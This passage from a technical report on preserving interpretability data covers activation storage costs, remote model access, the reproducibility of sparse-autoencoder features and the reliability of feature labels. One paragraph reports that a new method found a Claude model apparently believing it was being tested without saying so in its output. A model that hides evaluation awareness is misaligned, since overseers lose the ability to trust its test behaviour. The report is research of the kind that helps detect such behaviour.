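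McDougall and colleagues don't break down their 110 petabytes, so the formula can only be used to estimate the number of tokens from that total. Assuming three hook points per layer and four bytes per number, one token fed to all five sizes of Gemma 3 produces about 7.8 megabytes. At that rate, 110 petabytes would cover 14 billion tokens, or 7 billion each for the base and chat-tuned models. The total is plausible, since the first Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per dictionary.

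Recording more hook points multiplies the storage needed but adds little compute, because the model has to calculate those activations anyway. Saving every layer is therefore the least worthwhile option. Storage makes more sense for larger models, because their activation vectors grow more slowly than their parameter counts. Gemma 2 9B has about 3.5 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, but its vectors are only 1.6 times as wide. Storage should be most worthwhile for a single layer of a very large model.

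### The price of one harvest

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a recording of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire recorded the residual stream after one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression.

To do this, Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for serving large models quickly. The model only had to read finished text, which is much faster than writing because it can process many tokens at once. Each activation was first copied to a spare area of GPU memory. Separate threads then moved it to ordinary memory, matched it to its token and wrote it to disk, so that the model never had to wait for the disk. A node with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes needed

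3,000,000,000 ÷ (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or about six hours. With 80 GPUs, that is roughly 480 GPU-hours.

Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* gives $0.023 per gigabyte per month for Amazon's standard cloud storage. At that price, 33 terabytes cost about $760 a month. GPU rental prices vary a lot by provider and contract, so it is more useful to express the break-even point in terms of the hourly price r:

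months of storage for the price of one harvest = 480 × r ÷ 760 ≈ 0.63 × r

The table applies this to three illustrative prices. Its last column is for a group without Goodfire's software. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware, or about 13,400 GPU-hours.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of one harvest | Break-even, fast software | Break-even, slow software |
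|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $960 | 1.3 months | 3 years |
| $4 | $1,920 | 2.5 months | 6 years |
| $8 | $3,840 | 5 months | 12 years |

At $4, a group with fast software should keep the data only if someone will need the full set again within about ten weeks, while a group with slow software could keep it on disk for years.

Retail prices for running models lead to a similar answer. LLM Gateway lists *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* at $1.00 per million input tokens, so 3 billion tokens would cost $3,000, about the same as four months of storage. This is a rough check because the model is different and ordinary commercial services don't return activations.

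Lieberum and colleagues were much more favourable to storage. They calculated that regenerating activations once typically costs at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days. Storing the Kimi data for 100 days at Amazon's price cost about $2,500, so a new harvest would have to cost $25,000, or $52 per GPU-hour, to reach that ratio. With the slower software, $2 per GPU-hour would be enough. Differences in software speed could therefore explain much of the disagreement, and Google's own hard drives may well be cheaper than Amazon's retail storage. Lieberum and colleagues also expected to retrain dictionaries repeatedly with different settings, but they grant that generating activations as needed would be better if the team knew the right settings in advance, or had too little disk space or slow disks.

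Recording more layers soon changes the result. Storing the residual stream after each of Kimi K2's 61 layers would take about 2 petabytes and cost more than $40,000 a month. At $4 per GPU-hour, the break-even point would drop to less than two days, though moving so much data would also slow the harvest.

### Moving the data

Sending data from a shared archive to its users also costs money. Amazon charges 9 cents per gigabyte for most of the first 10 terabytes that leave its cloud in a month, and 8.5 cents for the next 40. Downloading the Kimi recording once would cost about $2,850, nearly as much as storing it for four months. If GPUs cost less than about $6 an hour, a second group with fast software would save money by recomputing the activations instead of downloading them.

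Users can avoid the charge by working where the data is stored. According to Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?*, Amazon doesn't charge for transfers from its storage to its other services in the same region. A university archive might not charge for downloads, but at 60 megabytes per second, downloading 33 terabytes would take more than six days, compared with six hours for the original harvest.

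Streaming the data during training isn't practical at that speed either. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte per second, about 18 times that speed, to keep a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B supplied. Their servers read each batch from disk once and passed it to several training jobs. This works well inside one data centre, where one team trains many dictionaries on the same activations, but groups in different places couldn't easily share the savings.

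### Can the recordings be made smaller?

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which need activations from all layers at once. The library can compute activations during training or store them beforehand, and storing them is worthwhile once training reuses each activation enough times. To save space, the library divides each layer's activations by a common scale factor, rounds them to one-byte integers, and compresses the result with zstd, a standard compression program.

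Draye and colleagues report up to 3.6 times less storage, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. For one run on Llama 3.2 1B with 300 million tokens, they report a larger reduction, from about 20 terabytes to around 4. This error may be acceptable to a team that can check its own transcoders afterwards, but an archive's users might want to study small differences between activations that the rounding could erase.

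Some researchers have to discard far more. For *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the researchers wanted activations from every block of six models that process images and text. Each image produces a grid of numbers per block, and storing the full grids for thousands of images would have taken too much space, so the researchers compressed them and accepted that this limited the claims they could make. In a shared archive, whoever chose the compression would limit what all later users could claim.

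Another option is to store fewer activations and reuse them. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying how much of it was repeats. In one series, every SAE was trained on 1.28 billion activations, but the stored set ranged from 10 million, each used 128 times, to the full 1.28 billion with no repeats.

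SAE quality, measured by explained variance (the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE reproduces), rose quickly with the size of the stored set and then levelled off. An SAE with about 16,000 features came within half a percentage point of its best score with 20 million stored activations, 64 times fewer than the full amount. One with about 128,000 features needed 160 million to do the same, 8 times fewer than the full amount. The smaller sets also gave good results in automatic tests of how well a language model could explain the features.

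The limit is that repetition can't teach an SAE about a concept missing from the stored text. If a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens were independent, a set of U activations would miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵁ

For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a set of activations from 20 million tokens would miss it about 14% of the time. A set from 160 million would almost certainly include it, though perhaps only 16 times. The size needed also depends on the text. In separate tests with 640 million training steps' worth of activations, an SAE for mathematical text needed twice as many stored activations as one for Python code. Koriagin and colleagues chose their sets after training on the full range of sizes, but an archive's builders would have to choose a size before knowing how large users' dictionaries would be.

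A smaller set is also cheaper to recompute, so this method doesn't change the break-even time, but much less money is at stake. At two bytes per number, 160 million activations from this layer take up 1.3 terabytes and cost about $30 a month to store. A repository could afford that for one layer from each of several popular models without much evidence of demand.

### Sending the experiment to the model

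With remote execution, research groups don't have to store activations in an archive or run large models themselves. Researchers use NNsight, software by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, to work with models running on machines provided by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

In one NNsight example, a researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher writes this intervention in a few lines of PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks. NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the model's own computation, instead of running them immediately. Links called getters take values out of the model for the researcher's code to use, and links called setters put new values in. The graph can't contain loops, so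 a change at layer 16 can't depend on a value at layer 20 that the change itself affects.

NNsight saves the graph as JSON and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. If the model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds part of the weights and receives the whole graph. The researcher's changes apply only to that request, so many people can share one copy of the model without interfering with one another.

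Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how much time this saves. On their own H100 GPUs, loading Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds. Activation patching, a standard experiment that replaces activations from one prompt with those from another, then took a third of a second for 32 examples. Sending the experiment to the remote service added a roughly constant delay, but the service was still faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. They then compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which the user's computer has to receive activations, change them and send them back. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster for interventions.

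The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for NDIF. At Amazon's list price, that would store Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes for less than four months. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four smaller A40s each. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, are "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads them on request. The H200 node has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, and Llama 3.1 405B takes up around 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the node can't hold both it and DeepSeek R1 at once.

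The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the NSF-funded machines to people with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. NDIF also counts over 110 papers that used it or NNsight, though some of those may not have used the shared machines, because NNsight also runs on a researcher's own hardware.

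A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested a European version with 16 researchers in May and June 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had eight GPUs and handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day. Half of the users who gave feedback estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, and a third estimated 30–50%. Few users gave feedback, and these fractions would fit a group of only six.

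The pilot also couldn't run different models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs less than a gigabyte, occupied a 48-gigabyte card. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters took five of the eight cards. Users reported freezes and interruptions, and some downloads of activation data took up to 30 minutes. Remote execution works best when an experiment returns a few numbers, but researchers who want activations in bulk face the same transfer problem as with an archive. Heithoff and colleagues also note that the system had no built-in support for training dictionaries remotely.

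Some software combines the two approaches. lmprobe, a tool for training simple classifiers on activations, can fetch activations through NDIF and store them on the user's computer, so later runs contact the service only for new prompts. A researcher can fetch everything before a deadline and keep working if the service goes down.

### When recomputation isn't possible

Outsiders can't access the internals of closed models such as Claude through recomputation or NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer similar remote access without revealing the weights, but this would last only as long as the company kept the model running. Activations the company had recorded might then be the only internal data that outsiders could ever study. They could train classifiers and dictionaries on the data, though they couldn't intervene in the model to test their conclusions. This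 is the strongest case for archiving raw activations, but it depends on companies being willing to release them.

The case for storing activations is weaker for retired open models, because an archive can keep the weights. With the weights, researchers can record activations from any layer for any text. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up as much space as activations from one of its layers for 25 million tokens. The case is also weaker for checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the residual stream after every layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 26 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. NDIF already lets users run checkpoints on request. Storing activations from checkpoints would be useful mainly if the developer planned to delete the checkpoints or refused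 to publish them.

Researchers can recompute an AI agent's activations without repeating its run. They can save the text and have the model read it again, which is how Goodfire made its recording. This matters because a long run can be expensive, and the websites and programs that the agent used may have changed by the next day. At four bytes per token, the text for the whole Kimi harvest would take up 12 gigabytes and cost about 30 cents a month to store. The saved text must include everything the model saw and wrote, including hidden instructions, reasoning and the results of tool calls. If anyone changed the model's activations during the run, the record must include those changes too.

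### Exact copies and small sets

Even with the same weights and text, two computers may produce slightly different activations. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs can add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how many texts they process together.

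These differences are usually tiny, but they can switch a feature on or off if its strength is close to the threshold. In a model like Kimi K2, which sends each token through a few of its specialized subnetworks, they can also change which ones are selected. OpenAI made a larger error of the same kind with GPT-2, when an optimized function altered many of the published activation values.

People who recompute activations on cheaper hardware may use a quantized model, whose weights have fewer bits. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examines whether a quantized model that behaves much like the original also keeps the same features. The researchers ran the same SAE on activations from both versions and compared the strength of each feature. As the title indicates, perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss the damage. A group could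 therefore reproduce a model's outputs quite well and still fail to reproduce a finding about its features.

Researchers can catch such problems without a full archive. If the original researchers publish activations for 1,000 tokens, others can check their setup against them before starting a large run. For one layer of Kimi K2, those activations take up about 14 megabytes at two bytes per number.

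Small sets are also useful for comparing methods. Koriagin and colleagues tested their SAEs on a million tokens held out from training. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for that many tokens take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If everyone tested their SAEs on the same file, nobody would need to run the language model for the basic measurements. Testing whether an SAE preserves the model's predictions would still require running the model.

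Students and researchers without GPUs could use similar files to train simple classifiers. For example, storing the last-token activations for 10,000 true and false statements, from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, would take 2.6 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop can handle a file of that size, and Amazon would charge about six cents a month to store it.

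## Do feature dictionaries stay useful long enough to archive?

Recorded activations stay correct for as long as anyone studies the model that produced them. A feature dictionary is an interpretation of those activations, and two groups that start from the same activations can end up with different dictionaries. To treat Neuronpedia's feature pages as permanent records, archivists need some evidence that retraining the dictionary would produce the same features. The pages' usefulness also depends on whether people still care about the model and the method a few years later.

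### The same data with a different random seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

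Features have no natural order, and feature 500 in one SAE might correspond to feature 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to match two lists so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They paired the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is fairly lenient, since two directions about 45 degrees apart still pass, but only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with an SAE of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared.

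Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower between larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. The older ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% overlap.

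Many of the features without a close match in the other SAE still look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

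The seed also matters when people compare dictionaries. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which someone who downloaded only the weights could not have known. Another group had reported good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

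### Which features come back?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The smaller dictionary may partly explain why this average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

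The researchers then deleted features and measured the effect. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable ones still did much more harm to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic explanations but only 11% of those for stable features. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

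An archive could put a reappearance rate next to every label, but measuring each rate requires training the same dictionary several times. Gemma Scope 2 has such repeated runs for only a few settings.

One-to-one matching can also exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose that one SAE has three features along three perpendicular axes, and another has a feature pointing equally along all three:

u = (1, 1, 1) ÷ √3

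Its cosine with each axis is 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58, so it matches none of them, even though it lies entirely in the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the unstable features in real SAEs differed from run to run but together occupied much the same region of activation space. Researchers could use an archive to describe that region with some confidence even if no single feature in it could be relied on.

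Researchers can also try to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. In the earlier *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs side by side with a penalty for differences between their features, which improved reconstruction on GPT-2 by up to 21%.

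But two SAEs can agree on a feature that isn't real. Marks and colleagues also used artificial data made from 512 known features. Features shared by two SAEs tended to be closer to the true ones, but in some runs about 15 features per SAE matched across SAEs without resembling anything in the data.

### Larger dictionaries divide concepts differently

Even if every seed gave the same result, someone would still have to choose how many features a dictionary should have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any size gives a "canonical" set, one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be broken down further. The paper used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

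SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it gets worse, both SAEs already represented the same information, and the new feature should replace an old one instead. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved reconstruction.

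Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. An SAE needs six features to describe three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, it can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features because fewer are active at once, even though they contain no new information.

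To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 features and trained a second SAE on its decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 elements and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini saw only descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variation in the directions.

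Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An archive would then hold several dictionaries for the same layer, ideally with links from a feature such as "Einstein" to related features in the smaller ones. Their study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the Llama result from Paulo and Belrose gives little reason to expect larger dictionaries to converge.

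### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful tools, and Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space. Whether this is enough depends on what people want to conclude. In the circuit-tracing example about Dallas, suppressing the features for "Texas" changed the model's answer. Because this was an experiment on the model, its result stands even if the next dictionary has no such features, provided the old directions are still available for anyone who wants to repeat it.

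Claims about what a model lacks are much less secure. A researcher who searches a dictionary for features about deception and finds none has learned little about the model, because a dictionary with another seed or size might have contained several. Counts are unreliable for the same reason. If an SAE has 40 features about chemistry, that number reflects the SAE's size as much as the model's knowledge of chemistry. Good test scores don't solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. An archive can safely preserve dictionaries as tools for studying a model, but it would mislead people if it presented one as a complete list of the model's features.

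### Carrying a dictionary to a new model

Google DeepMind trained a new set of dictionaries when Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, and labels don't automatically carry over from one set to the next. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) calls the repeated work of interpreting each new model a "transparency tax" and proposes doing most of that work once.

Their "atlas" is a labelled Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They run the same 500,000 short texts through Gemma and through a new model, and record the strongest response of every atlas feature and every unit of the new model to each text. This gives two tables, C for the atlas and A for the new model, with one row per text. A method called orthogonal Procrustes then looks for the rotation or reflection T that lines them up best:

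minimize ‖A − C Tᵀ‖², with T Tᵀ = I

A researcher can now use T to translate an atlas feature, such as one for chess, into a direction in the new model. Units that line up with this direction should respond to chess, and adding the direction to the model's activations should make it write about chess.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method nearly always ranked the right unit first when tested on 454 units with reliable descriptions. Steering several layers of Llama at once closed about 85% of the gap between the usual share of on-topic texts and 100%. On GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, steering closed only about 24% of the gap.

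In a stricter test, the researchers ranked texts by how strongly they activated an atlas feature, then ranked them again using the feature's translation in the new model. The translations scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.046. This is good enough for a first search but too imprecise to treat the new model's direction as the same feature. The atlas also can't reveal concepts for which it has no feature, and these may be what is interesting about a newer model.

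In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train one dictionary from the beginning for four models with around a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, because their activations differ in width and scale. The models share one feature numbering, so feature 500 should mean the same thing in all four.

The models cut text into different tokens, so the software first finds stretches where all the tokens add up to the same text. Each encoder then gives every feature a strength, and the models vote on which features to use:

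votes = a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + …

Here a₁ is the list of strengths from the first model, and the division stops a model with large activations from dominating the selection. For example, suppose two models have strengths of (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4) for three features. Adding these gives (30, 43, 4), so the top two features are the first model's two strongest. Dividing by the lengths, 50 and 5, before adding gives (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the top two now include the second model's strongest feature. Half of the time during training, the selection uses only one model's strengths, so that people can later use the dictionary with a single model. The training also requires each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations.

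The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. When the top 128 features were selected separately for each of the four models, an average of 59 per token were the same in all four. Clear labels transferred well, but only about 11% of cases passed the researchers' test for clarity, similar to the rate for ordinary SAEs, so most features had no label clear enough to transfer.

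Measures of what activates a feature had correlations of about 0.9 between models, but the correlation for faithfulness, which concerns a feature's effect on what the model writes, was 0.37. Ognev and colleagues therefore describe the functional match as partial. A label such as "chess" could be right for a new model even if a steering experiment from the old model fails on it.

Ognev and colleagues could add new models later, which is their most useful result for an archive. They froze the shared features and their labels, and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. Qwen3.5, which has a partly different architecture, reached about 97% of the quality of its own SAE. A chat-tuned Llama 3.2 and a model from Tencent did slightly better than their own SAEs. Attaching Gemma 3 with a linear alignment similar to Puri and colleagues' gave only 69%, though that method wasn't designed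 for reconstruction.

Each new model still needs its own training run, so a common numbering mostly avoids redoing labels and the work that refers to them. The models were all small, the training text was English, and the activations came from a single point about 85% of the way through each network. The researchers also found two separate features for "United", so a common numbering doesn't fix the problems that Leask and colleagues identified.

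### Do features have anything like a sky?

Old astronomical catalogues remain usable partly because all astronomers observe the same sky. Right ascension and declination, the celestial versions of longitude and latitude, give the position of a star or galaxy. An astronomer who finds a radio source can look up the same position in a catalogue made decades earlier with visible light, even though nobody planned for the two sets of observations to be used together. Stars move slightly, so catalogues give a date for each position.

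Feature dictionaries for the same layer of the same model share a coordinate system. For example, every dictionary for the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2 describes directions in the same 768-dimensional space, which stays the same unless the weights change, so researchers can compare two SAEs without converting anything first. A repository could let people search by direction, for instance by returning every archived feature within 45 degrees of a given one, whatever its number or label.

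Two SAEs may share fewer than half of their features, whereas two surveys of the same part of the sky will mostly record the same bright stars. The less stable features are more like constellations than stars, since different cultures have grouped the same stars into different figures.

Different models don't even share a set of coordinates. Their activation vectors have different widths, and the same position in two vectors has no shared meaning. SharedSAE's numbering is an attempt to create coordinates that new models can adopt, but it started from four small models, which researchers don't all have to study the way astronomers all have to observe the same sky.

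### The methods keep changing

A stable dictionary for a popular model could still go out of use if researchers prefer another method. Transcoders were an early sign of this. Leask and colleagues mention that they were used to simplify the analysis of a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, and circuit tracing later gave researchers a reason to choose transcoders where they might previously have chosen SAEs. The methods that appeared in 2026 differ more from the original design.

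A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

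Natural language autoencoders have no fixed list of features to number or label, so a format built around feature pages doesn't suit them. Each one also depends on a particular layer of a particular model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder can be reused after its model is fine-tuned. For light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 7B and two Gemma 3 models, the autoencoders worked about as well as before. For Llama 3.3 70B, quality fell noticeably, especially on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B was useless for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

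The Jacobian lens reads concepts from the middle of a model by calculating how small changes there would affect its later computation. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The lens averages it over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, and each model needs its own lens. When Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the model hadn't written the word.

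A better version of the Jacobian lens was available by October 2026, about three months after Neuronpedia launched its page for the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their J++ lens divides activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. The new lens is still one linear map per layer, so people can use it in place of the old one without changing their tools.

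*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), a classical statistical method. Along a random direction, the values of many activations tend to form something close to a bell curve, but a direction that responds to only a few kinds of text has mostly small values and a few very large ones. ICA therefore searches for directions whose values look least like a bell curve, and it needs no neural network. It finds far fewer directions than an SAE, at most one for each number in the activation.

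*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, questions whether researchers need dictionaries at all. Its working hypothesis is that people misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most individual neurons are understandable even in very large models. If this is right, Microscope-style collections of neurons would be safer to archive, because a neuron is part of the model itself and its number doesn't depend on the seed used to train a dictionary.

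### Changing priorities at the large laboratories

The companies that could afford the largest dictionaries have become less committed to them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research after negative results on practical tasks. For detecting harmful requests, simple linear classifiers trained directly on activations did better than classifiers that used SAE features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards safety problems on which researchers can measure progress.

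Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more tractable and already supports some of Anthropic's monitoring.

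These decisions make it less likely that companies will keep paying for ever larger dictionaries, but work on dictionaries continues. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its announcement. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) of Anthropic reported on a new kind of SAE in *Circuits Updates* and called SAEs a valuable tool.

### What later methods can reuse

Old dictionaries remain useful for comparison. Liu and Han tested ICA against public SAEs, so they did not need to train their own. They found ICA competitive at picking out concepts with a few directions, and better at altering one concept without disturbing others when they changed only a small or moderate number of directions. Puri and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE from 2024 for a purpose its makers probably did not foresee. Models can also remain useful for research after they are commercially outdated.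 Liu and Han were still using GPT-2 in 2026, as were Gerasimov and colleagues.

Stored activations would seem even safer, since later researchers could apply whatever method they liked. This works well for ICA. Liu and Han needed only a million activations per layer, which take up 4.6 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B at two bytes per number. For some other methods, the activations aren't enough:

| Method | What researchers would share | Do stored activations suffice to make it? |
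|---|---|---|
| SAE | A dictionary | Yes |
| Transcoder | A dictionary | Only if the archive has both the input and the output of the MLP |
| ICA | A smaller set of directions | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained language models | No, it starts from copies of the model |
| Jacobian lens | One linear map per layer | No, it needs derivatives from the running model |

This is another reason to preserve the weights of open models first, and it weakens the case for archiving activations from closed models. If Anthropic released activations from an old version of Claude, outsiders could train SAEs on them or run ICA. Without the weights, though, they couldn't fit a Jacobian lens or follow the published recipe for a natural language autoencoder, so only Anthropic could use two of the newest interpretability methods on that model.

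## How far can shared feature labels be trusted?

People usually choose features by searching for a word such as "deception" and looking at the features whose labels match. They rarely compare directions in a dictionary, so their results depend on how accurate the labels are.

### How a language model labels and scores a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the labeling process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active and so could not be labeled. For the others, the software collects 32-token excerpts, marks the tokens on which the feature is active and lists the activation strengths. A language model then describes what the excerpts have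 in common.

The instructions include a practice case in which the marked phrases are "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the right answer is that they are common idioms in positive text. They also allow the model to leave out uninformative excerpts. This keeps labels short, but readers don't learn about the excerpts that didn't fit.

To score a label, the software gives it to a language model and tests whether the model can predict where the feature is active. In OpenAI's original method, simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature is active at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. OpenAI used simulation to score labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and reports that just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

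Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests. Suppose the label is "words related to the tight end position in American football". In detection, the model sees five excerpts and picks those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the excerpts have marked tokens, and the model has to say whether the right ones are marked. The researchers also asked people to rate 81 labels and compared the ratings with the automatic scores:

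| Method | Task | Cost per 100,000 features, using Llama 70B | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the strength at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick the excerpts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Pick the excerpts with the right tokens marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compare label and excerpt with a small text-matching model | About $50 | 0.32 |

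Scoring can still cost much more than labelling. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the researchers spent about $5 on labelling 540 features and $45 on scoring the labels. At those prices, a group with a small budget can publish ten times as many labels if it doesn't check any of them.

### A label that fits only the strongest examples

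The choice of excerpts strongly affects the label. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a language model was given only the excerpts on which a feature was strongest. It described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When the excerpts came from the whole range of strengths, the label also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which share their first four letters with "buffer" but have little to do with its meaning.

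The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93. Paulo and colleagues normally test a label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. In a test of that size, a score of 0.74 means 148 correct answers out of 200. If the model rejected all 100 inactive excerpts, it recognised only 48 of the active ones. The narrow label describes the excerpts with the strongest activations well, so a test that used only those would not have revealed the problem.

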